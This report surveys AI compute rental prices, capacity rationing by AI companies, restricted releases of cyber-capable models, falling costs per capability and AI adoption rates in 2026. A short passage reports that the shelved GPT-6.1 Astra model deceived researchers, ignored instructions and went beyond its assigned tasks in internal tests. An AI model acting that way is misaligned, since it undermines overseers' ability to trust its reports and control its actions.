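On 3 December, brokers told The Information that AI startups were quietly looking for customers to rent their spare servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One of the startups was a well-known company that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, according to *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026). A day later, SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 had dropped 10 percent in November. It was the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (凤凰网, 2026).

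### A glut, newer chips or a local easing

Spare capacity was small compared with the world's supply. Anthropic's 50,000 H200s do about as much arithmetic as the same number of H100s, so they made up only a quarter of one percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. New American rules also stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres, so those data centres needed other tenants. The head of one cloud company estimated that this might free up 1 gigawatt (Сизов, 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*), which is 7 to 10 percent of what Amodei thought the industry was building in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated only 0.3 gigawatts.

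Rental prices were also still high. Ornn's price for a B200 was $8.92 an hour in early December, below its November peak but 40 percent higher than three months before. SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise of 20 percent, to $6.62. Even at $5 an hour, SpaceX's discounted H200s cost more than twice as much as an H100 on a one-year contract had in March, though the H200 has more memory and the contracts may differ in other ways. If there were far too many chips, customers would probably not pay this much for old ones.

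Newer chips explain some of the change. Anthropic gave up H200s after securing large amounts of newer capacity, and NVIDIA's next generation is due in large numbers in 2027. A customer offered a lease on today's chips may therefore want a discount or a shorter term. But the B300's price had fallen further than the much older H200's on Ornn's index, so the replacement of old chips can't explain the whole change.

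SemiAnalysis thinks the market for shorter leases is starting to work again. For most of 2026, large AI labs and cloud companies took almost all new chips on contracts of up to five years. That left few for shorter leases, and the small number of deals distorted prices. Now NVIDIA and its partners are preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent chips on short terms. Buyers can already negotiate for 20,000 GB300s available from February 2027.

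Musk also said that rents were falling for groups of up to about 5,000 chips that didn't need fast connections, but rising for large, closely connected clusters. SpaceX rents out chips, so he benefits if customers believe this. But SpaceX was also trying to rent working GB300s to run its Grok model, so it could use its unrented chips in Colossus 2 for training. The 20,000-chip offers suggest that the market may be easing for somewhat larger clusters than he said.

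The rents therefore suggest a local easing more than a worldwide glut. Some developers had reserved more chips than they needed while others could hardly find any, and subletting moves capacity from the first group to the second. But McKay notes that the available price data come mostly from neoclouds, while the largest cloud companies account for far more of the demand. Rents on five-year leases also don't reflect changes in demand, because the tenant keeps paying the agreed rent even if it no longer needs the chips.

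Customer spending gives more reason for concern. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that businesses were using many more tokens in late 2026, but their spending on AI had slowed sharply as token prices fell. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. If cheaper tokens don't attract enough new use, AI companies will have trouble paying the higher chip rents. Many of the chips companies ordered during the shortage will arrive in 2027, whether or not demand has kept growing tenfold.

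## How scarce capacity and restricted models are shared out

When chips ran short in 2026, the leading AI companies had to choose which customers would wait. They also withheld some models from most customers for safety reasons, which would have delayed access even with plenty of chips.

### Prices, limits and other ways to ration

A provider that is short of capacity has six main options, and each makes different people wait:

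| Measure | Who waits or goes without |
|---|---|
| Raise prices | People whose tasks are worth less to them than the new price |
| Limit usage | The heaviest users, until their allowance resets |
| Answer more slowly | Everyone a little, or only those who don't pay extra for speed |
| Switch users to smaller models | Mostly free users, who get an answer at once but from a weaker model |
| Close a product | All of that product's users, for good |
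| Refuse new customers | Anyone who arrives late, even if they would pay more |

Users may not notice a switch to a smaller model. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim points to ChatGPT's Auto setting, which chooses a model for each question and can send easy ones to a cheaper model. Epoch AI expects a lasting shortage to make the best models more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Those users might still get better answers than before, because small models are improving quickly.

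A shortage normally raises prices, but AI companies sell much of their service through fixed monthly subscriptions. Heim points out that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much. Suppose 1,000 people pay $20 a month each. If 950 of them use $5 worth of computing and the other 50 use $300 worth, the company spends $19,750 to earn $20,000. Raising the price to $25 would drive away some light users but few heavy ones, who would still get $300 worth of computing for $25. Capping everyone at $100 worth of computing would cut the load by about half, and 95 percent of subscribers would never reach the cap.

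Real usage can be just as uneven. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude in July 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. It also said that one user on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025).

Companies also fear losing customers to rivals. Heim thinks they prefer limits for now because everyone can still try the product. Limits can drive customers away too. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. But a company can apply a limit at only the busiest times of day, while a monthly price is the same at every hour.

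### The spring of 2026

In late March, some of Claude's heaviest users complained that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic said that usage now counted more heavily against this allowance on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, when it is afternoon in Europe. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic expected about 7 percent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. The change affected subscribers to the $20 Pro plan most, and about 2 percent of those on the largest plan, Max 20x. Weekly limits stayed the same, so programmers could avoid the restriction by running long jobs in the evening.

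Anthropic's service was also unreliable. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Claude's programming interface was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. It was down for about 23 hours in total, whereas the 99.99 percent availability that established cloud companies typically maintain would have meant 13 minutes. An outage makes every customer wait, including those who pay the most. The founder of Retool, a software company, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

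OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video generator, partly to free up computing power for coding and business tools. The app and website were to close on 26 April, and the programming interface in September. OpenAI also introduced a $100 plan for long coding sessions and set daily limits on the cheaper Plus plan, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, announced new limits on its Copilot coding assistant on 10 April. Users who reached a limit had to wait or switch to another model. GitHub also paused new Copilot sign-ups that spring, which protected existing customers but kept new ones out.

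Anthropic's peak-hour limits lasted about six weeks. On 6 May, after signing deals for more chips, the company removed them for Pro and Max subscribers and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, according to Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)*.

### Limits in late 2026

By December, access to Anthropic's best public models, the Fable family, depended on how much a customer paid. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, free users have no access, and Pro subscribers pay extra each time they use Fable, apart from temporary launch offers. Subscribers to Max ($100 or $200 a month) and Ultra can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, then have to pay for further use or switch to a weaker model. Fable uses up the allowance faster than other models do.

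Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable from subscriptions entirely because it was short of computing power. It postponed the removal several times, which Willison (2026) attributes partly to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same class. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* adds that Sol cost a third as much. On 20 July, Anthropic made Fable a regular part of the Max plans, which cost $100 or more, but gave subscribers to the $20 Pro plan only a single $100 credit. It ended a temporary bonus at the same time, which cut the overall allowance by a third.

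OpenAI also ran short of capacity after releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A week later it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which allowed 20 times as much use as Plus. Its head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said this plan put the most strain on its systems, and that pausing sign-ups was the smallest step that would keep access as broad as possible. OpenAI had paused sign-ups to its $20 plan for the same reason in November 2023 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). European businesses also couldn't yet use Astra in an EU data zone, which some companies need to keep their data inside the European Union, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*.

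By October, new customers could buy the $200 plan again, but with a smaller allowance for OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, existing subscribers would drop to the same allowance after 29 October. By late November, when rents for some chips were falling, OpenAI had cancelled the cut for existing subscribers and doubled the smaller allowance. It had also doubled the agent allowances on its $100 and $500 plans, but not on Plus.

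Subscribers can also trade some of their allowance for speed. OpenAI's Fast mode uses up the allowance 2.5 times as quickly as normal, and Ultrafast eight times as quickly for GPT-6 Astra. The high rates make sense because fast answers need small batches.

### Customers and research

AI companies used much of their computing power for research while they were limiting their customers' use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving models, so research and development made up about 60 percent of the total. The serving figure is less certain because Epoch AI derived it from a reported profit margin. Heim also cites reports that research takes about 60 percent of AI companies' computing, while Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was closer to half.

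Anthropic and OpenAI now spend far more on computing than they did in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI reported in September that OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 was about $50 billion, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. These totals don't show how much went to serving customers, so the 2025 split may be out of date.

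A company that uses 60% of its chips for research and 40% for serving customers could move a tenth of its chips from research to serving. Serving capacity would rise by a quarter and research capacity would fall by a sixth. Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic would have to do something like this to keep Fable in its subscriptions. The company's next model would then be weaker or delayed. Denain and Wu explain that research computing includes much more than the final training run, such as experiments, generating training data and work on models that are never released. A company can therefore postpone some research without stopping the training of its next model.

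Some chips can serve customers and train models at different times of day. Customers mostly use AI while they are awake, but training can run at any hour, and Anthropic schedules some of it around the busy periods. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models on their own clouds, but the labs may not be able to reassign the chips that serve those customers to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

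### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The number of organisations was first reported as about 40, and Anthropic later said it was roughly 50. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic warned that attackers might use such a model before software makers had used it to test their own defences, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

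Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company added about 150 organisations to the project and said it was working towards a general release, but it did not yet have strong enough safeguards for one and knew of no other developer that did.

One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Comparable general ability therefore reached the public nine weeks after it reached selected partners, but most people still had no access to the hacking abilities that had made Mythos worth restricting.

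Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains. The government was concerned about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In the 12 weeks after the Mythos announcement, the public had been able to use Fable for only about three days.

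*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That restriction was brief too, since GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with Fable by 12 July. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but one rival had one in less than six weeks. Open-weight models take longer. In October, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months.

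### The delayed and shelved Astra models

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Anthropic said that month that its own safeguards were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggests the two companies could end up on different release schedules as a result.

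OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations two days later, with paying users to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that the new automatic checks could interrupt legitimate work, so even people with access might have to wait.

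On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users waited less than two months longer than planned for a newer Astra.

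### Who benefits from a head start

Restricted release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the limits on Mythos were necessary because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders need the time because, Anthropic says, checking flaws, reporting them and installing fixes now takes longer than finding them. The company chose partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

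So far, there is no sign of a surge in attacks on ordinary people. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. The polls could also miss unpublicized attacks on companies.

The investor Tunguz worries that access to the best models is becoming a "gated privilege". He expects providers to favour their most profitable or strategic customers, and rich companies to outbid the rest. Anthropic had admitted only about 200 organisations to Project Glasswing by June, though it thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Starting with the most widely used software may prevent the most harm, but smaller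 software makers face the same attackers with less help.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is restricting a model for safety or to save chips. OpenAI limited some of Astra's abilities for safety, but Osmonbekov reports that the company released the model first to a handful of business customers to give itself time to add capacity.

Even short delays can add up to a lasting advantage if they happen with every release. If a developer releases a new model every 13 weeks and gives selected partners each one nine weeks early, the partners will have a better model than everyone else about 70 percent of the time. The developer's own staff can start even earlier, while a model is still being tested, and their use of AI is growing. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month.

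## How the same capability becomes cheaper and runs on less hardware

People who can't get or afford the newest model can often get the same ability from a cheaper one within a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year. Many AI bills have risen anyway, because users move to the newest model and give it longer tasks.

### Smaller models, better software and newer chips

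Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The developer gives the large model, called the teacher, many questions and records its answers, then trains the small model to answer the same way. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also record the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. A model with 7 billion weights needs a tenth of the memory of one with 70 billion, and a tenth of the arithmetic per token. The small model usually keeps common skills better than rare facts, because it has fewer weights to store facts in.

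A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it for longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training text per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models were trained on 20 times as much text per parameter as a 2022 study recommended for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. The developer pays for the extra training once, and every token the model later generates is cheaper than it would be from a larger model.

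Using fewer active parameters saves arithmetic but not memory. For each token, Kimi K2.6 does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would do if it used all its parameters, but the chips still have to hold all trillion parameters. A looped transformer saves memory instead. It passes the data through the same layers several times, so it needs fewer parameters for the same amount of arithmetic. Thinking Machines released one, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), no model with as few active parameters scored higher on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

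Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory to a quarter but introduces some rounding errors. It can also make decode up to four times as fast when reading the weights takes most of the time. The savings from distillation and 4-bit storage multiply. A 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, while a 7-billion-weight model distilled from it and stored at 4 bits takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

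Better serving software gets more output from the same chips through batching, speculative decoding and bug fixes. SemiAnalysis recorded a 7.7-fold gain for Kimi K2.5 within 25 days from software alone. Newer chips lower costs more steadily, with a dollar buying about 30 percent more computing power each year. Faster arithmetic is only part of the hardware gain. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, had grown 4.6-fold.

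*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and that better algorithms alone would have cut it by a factor of about three. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers accounted for the rest.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They measured the cost of answering a question, so a model that needs fewer tokens counts as cheaper even at the same price per token. The cost fell by 47 percent a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year.

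Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. On 31 January 2025, a new OpenAI model could reach that score for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question, which raised the number of answers $100 could buy from about 330 to 250,000. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but in Epoch AI's own data, that date is for the smaller o3-mini, and o3 is dated 16 April.

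In this example, the cost fell more than 90-fold a year, much faster than the average. One reason is that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They drop by 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32 percent two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the task. Costs fall 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics.

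Costs fell even faster in the autumn of 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. At a rate of 13-fold a year, a drop that large would take about nine months.

### Why other estimates are lower

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Other researchers have found slower falls using different methods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) covers sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from nearly every major developer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses listed prices for thousands of models to estimate the trend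 from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Source | What it follows | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 92 percent (13-fold) |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu | Price per token at fixed capability, weighted by use | 71 percent (3.4-fold) |
| Zhu | Listed price per token at fixed capability, unweighted | 40 percent (1.7-fold) |
| Zhang, Zhang and Xu | Average price per token that buyers paid | 17 percent (1.2-fold) |

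Roodman and Bye track only the cheapest option, while Zhu's figure reflects the whole market, including many models that are poor value. Zhu found no fall in prices between January and July 2026. Zhu also couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but the data for that test covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data and included only one measurement of how many tokens each model used.

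A buyer has to keep switching models to get the full benefit of falling prices. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that the listed price of a given model changed in only 3.5 percent of weeks, and that when the price of a widely used model did change, it rose as often as it fell. A company that stays with one model may pay the same price per token for years.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points. This lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Catching up could take longer, because Epoch AI says the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

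How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill. Epoch AI's latest figure, from October 2026, is six to seven months for cybersecurity, and the UK government's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

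Kimi K2.6 scored close to GPT-5 about eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and K2.6 was on public leaderboards by 23 April 2026. The difference in their scores depends on the test. A ranking in Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter put K2.6 29th among 1,064 model versions and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, 11th.

Older capabilities can still have serious effects when anyone can run them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

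### Models for home computers

Few people can run Kimi K2.6 at home, because it has a trillion weights. The best graphics cards for home computers have about 32 gigabytes of memory, which at 4 bits per weight could hold at most 64 billion weights, and fewer if some memory is left for the KV cache.

Smaller models have improved quickly enough to make up for much of this difference. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a home graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. This held on several measures, including GPQA and a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If the lag has stayed the same, a good home computer in December 2026 can match the test scores of the best models of December 2025. It would still be less suitable for work that needs very long texts or many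 agents at once, because each session's KV cache takes up memory.

### How bills rise while prices fall

The newest model often costs more per token than the one it replaces. OpenAI charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, but $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The podcast AI Signal Daily reported that OpenRouter customers paid 49 to 92 percent more in practice for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

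A company's AI spending can rise even as the cost of a given capability falls. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 programming jobs a month, each using 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. At Sol's prices, each job costs 50 cents and the monthly bill is $500. A year later, if costs fall 13-fold, Epoch AI's average rate, a cheaper model could do the same jobs for about $38 a month. But if the company moves to a new model at Astra's prices and gives it harder jobs that use four times as many tokens, each job costs $5 and the monthly bill rises tenfold to $5,000.

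Four times as many tokens is a modest assumption for an agent, because doubling the number of steps in a job can nearly quadruple its input.

Many buyers behave like this company. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period. Buyers seemed to care more about capability than price. A model one standard deviation more capable than another had about 15 times its share, while a model at half the price had only about 60 percent more share. The true effect of price may be larger, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't show.

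The newest model matters less for some work. A leading model's share of use halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Translators satisfied with last year's quality can save money by switching to a cheaper model that matches it.

### Whether cheaper AI raises total spending

Economists measure the response of demand to price by its elasticity, ε. If the quantity people buy is proportional to 1/p^ε, where p is the price, then

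total spending ∝ p^(1−ε)

If the price falls to a tenth, spending halves when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.7, stays the same when it is 1, and doubles when it is 1.3. The last case is called the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated in August 2026 that a given level of AI had become about 30 times cheaper in a year. It predicts that spending will rise because jobs such as reading every paper on a topic become affordable.

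OpenRouter's figures seem to support this. Its customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, while the price at fixed capability fell by a factor of about 3.4. Customers were therefore buying about 41 times as much, adjusted for capability. If the lower price had caused all of this growth, ε would be about 3.

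That is almost certainly too high, because better models and coding agents also raised demand, and OpenRouter gained new customers. Its revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI developers, so it isn't typical of the whole market.

In Ramp's data from late 2026, businesses' spending slowed even as their token use grew, which suggests a weaker response to lower prices. If spending stopped growing while prices kept falling, and nothing else affected demand, ε would be 1. According to Epoch AI, spending on computing was still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but this is a weak sign of customer demand because much of the money pays for research. Token prices have fallen and spending has risen since 2024, but the data don't show how much of the increase the lower prices caused.

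### When equal scores hide a difference

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in real work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the top scores on Epoch AI's index. But in November 2026, Epoch AI tested them and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none of the six met the standard it sets for employees.

Whether two models appear equally capable can depend on the choice of tests. In early September, Artificial Analysis's index showed GPT-6 Astra performing about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis revised the index on 4 September, and the new version put Astra 6 points ahead. Buyers who relied on the first version might have concluded that Astra's higher price got them no better performance.

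Models can look better than they are on public tests, because the questions may have ended up in their training data. *How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open-weight models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks used to compare older and newer models and found signs consistent with such leaks in six.

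Matching an older model is also weak evidence that a model is close to the best one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

Benchmark costs also leave out the cost of having people check the results. Suppose one model costs 50 cents per attempt, another costs 4 cents, and having a person check each attempt costs $2. If both models succeed 90 percent of the time, a correct result costs $2.78 with the first and $2.27 with the second, so a 92 percent cut in the price of AI saves only 18 percent. If the second model matches the first on benchmarks but succeeds only 70 percent of the time on a company's own work, each correct result costs $2.91, more than the $2.78 with the first model.

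## How many people and firms use AI, and how much

Between a third and three fifths of working-age Americans use generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images), depending on how researchers count. Far fewer use it every day, and Americans spend about 5 percent of their working hours using it.

### Why the American figures disagree

Generative AI reached 53 percent adoption within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field. This figure covers only people aged 18 to 64 in the United States, though readers can easily take it as global because the report compares countries in the next sentence. The figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that asks workers whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who answers yes to either counts as a user, as FRED's *Generative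 Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* explains. The survey asks people without a job a single question about whether they use it.

Later rounds of the survey found higher adoption. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results, reports 60.8 percent for August 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which follows several surveys, reports 62 percent for May.

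Microsoft's estimate for the United States is about half as high. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts it at 31.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports 33.0 percent for the second. Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64, almost the same group as the survey, so age explains little of the difference. The survey's question has no time limit, so someone who uses a chatbot twice a year can answer yes. Microsoft estimates how many people used an AI product during each quarter, mainly from records of visits to AI websites.

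Other surveys give figures in between. The Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of US adults use chatbots, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Sixty percent read the AI summaries above search results, so some people read AI output without using a chatbot. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) describes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 57 percent said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. Household figures are higher than individual ones because a household counts if any member uses AI. If two adults live together and each independently has a 40 percent chance of using AI, 64 percent of such households contain a user.

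### How Microsoft counts users

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's method for estimating AI use. Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, leaving out people who hardly use their computers. It multiplies this by an estimate of the share of people who have a computer or tablet, then adds phone users based on how much of the country's web traffic comes from phones.

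Suppose 30 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and 90 percent of its people have a computer. That makes 27 percent of the population AI users on a computer. If phones generate 0.8 times as much web traffic as computers, the method assumes that 21.6 percent use AI on a phone. Some people do both, and the method estimates this overlap by multiplying the two shares, which gives 5.8 percent. The total is

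27 + 21.6 − 5.8 = 42.8 percent

This treats phone use and computer use as independent, when in fact people who use AI on a computer are more likely to use it on a phone too. Misra and colleagues expect the resulting overestimate to be slight, but if every phone user in the example also used AI on a computer, the correct total would be only 27 percent. Correcting the overestimate would widen the gap between Microsoft's figures and the surveys. Microsoft's figures could miss people who use AI only inside another program, such as a word processor, though some of them may not mention it in a survey either.

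Many Windows users refuse to share their data, particularly in parts of Europe. For countries with below-average sharing, Microsoft combines the measured rate of AI use with the world average. If a country's sharing rate is half the average, the two figures get equal weight, so a measured 50 percent and a world average of 18 percent would become 34 percent. Small differences in rank between European countries may therefore not reflect real differences in use. Data are also limited for China, Russia and Iran. This makes the world total less certain because China's population is so large.

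### Differences between countries

Microsoft estimated that 17.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used AI in the first quarter of 2026, and 18.8 percent in the second. About 5.3 billion people are in that age group, so 18.8 percent is about a billion users. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* had earlier reported more than 1.2 billion, but that figure included everyone who had ever used an AI tool.

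The United Arab Emirates had the highest AI adoption rate in the second quarter, at 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore at 64.3 percent, as Nam (2026) reports in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. The United States, which produces many of the leading models, ranked 21st. Richer countries generally have more users, but Misra and colleagues found that the United States and Denmark had fewer than their incomes would predict.

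South Korea's share rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. Microsoft thinks one reason was that models got better at Korean, since ChatGPT use there surged after the release of GPT-5, which handled the language much better than earlier models. Japan's share also grew as models improved in Japanese, although new government policies took effect there around the same time.

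Poorer countries no longer have to wait long for new technology to arrive. The delay between rich and developing countries has practically disappeared for generative AI, according to 이데일리's *인터넷은 6년, 챗GPT는 5개월…AI 확산 속도 역대급* (2026). But the share of people who use it still differs. Microsoft's figures for the richer "Global North" and the poorer "Global South" are:

| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
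|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference in percentage points | 9.8 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but has hardly changed in relative terms. In the second quarter, the number of users grew slightly faster in the South (5.2 percent) than in the North (4.7 percent). Internet access explains much of the gap, since 90.1 percent of people in the North have it, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Among people with internet access, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI in the first quarter.

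### AI at work

Surveys give conflicting results on whether the share of American workers using AI is still growing. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share using generative AI for their job rose from 40.7 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026 (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). By August it had fallen to 40.5 percent, which could be a real decline or just variation between samples.

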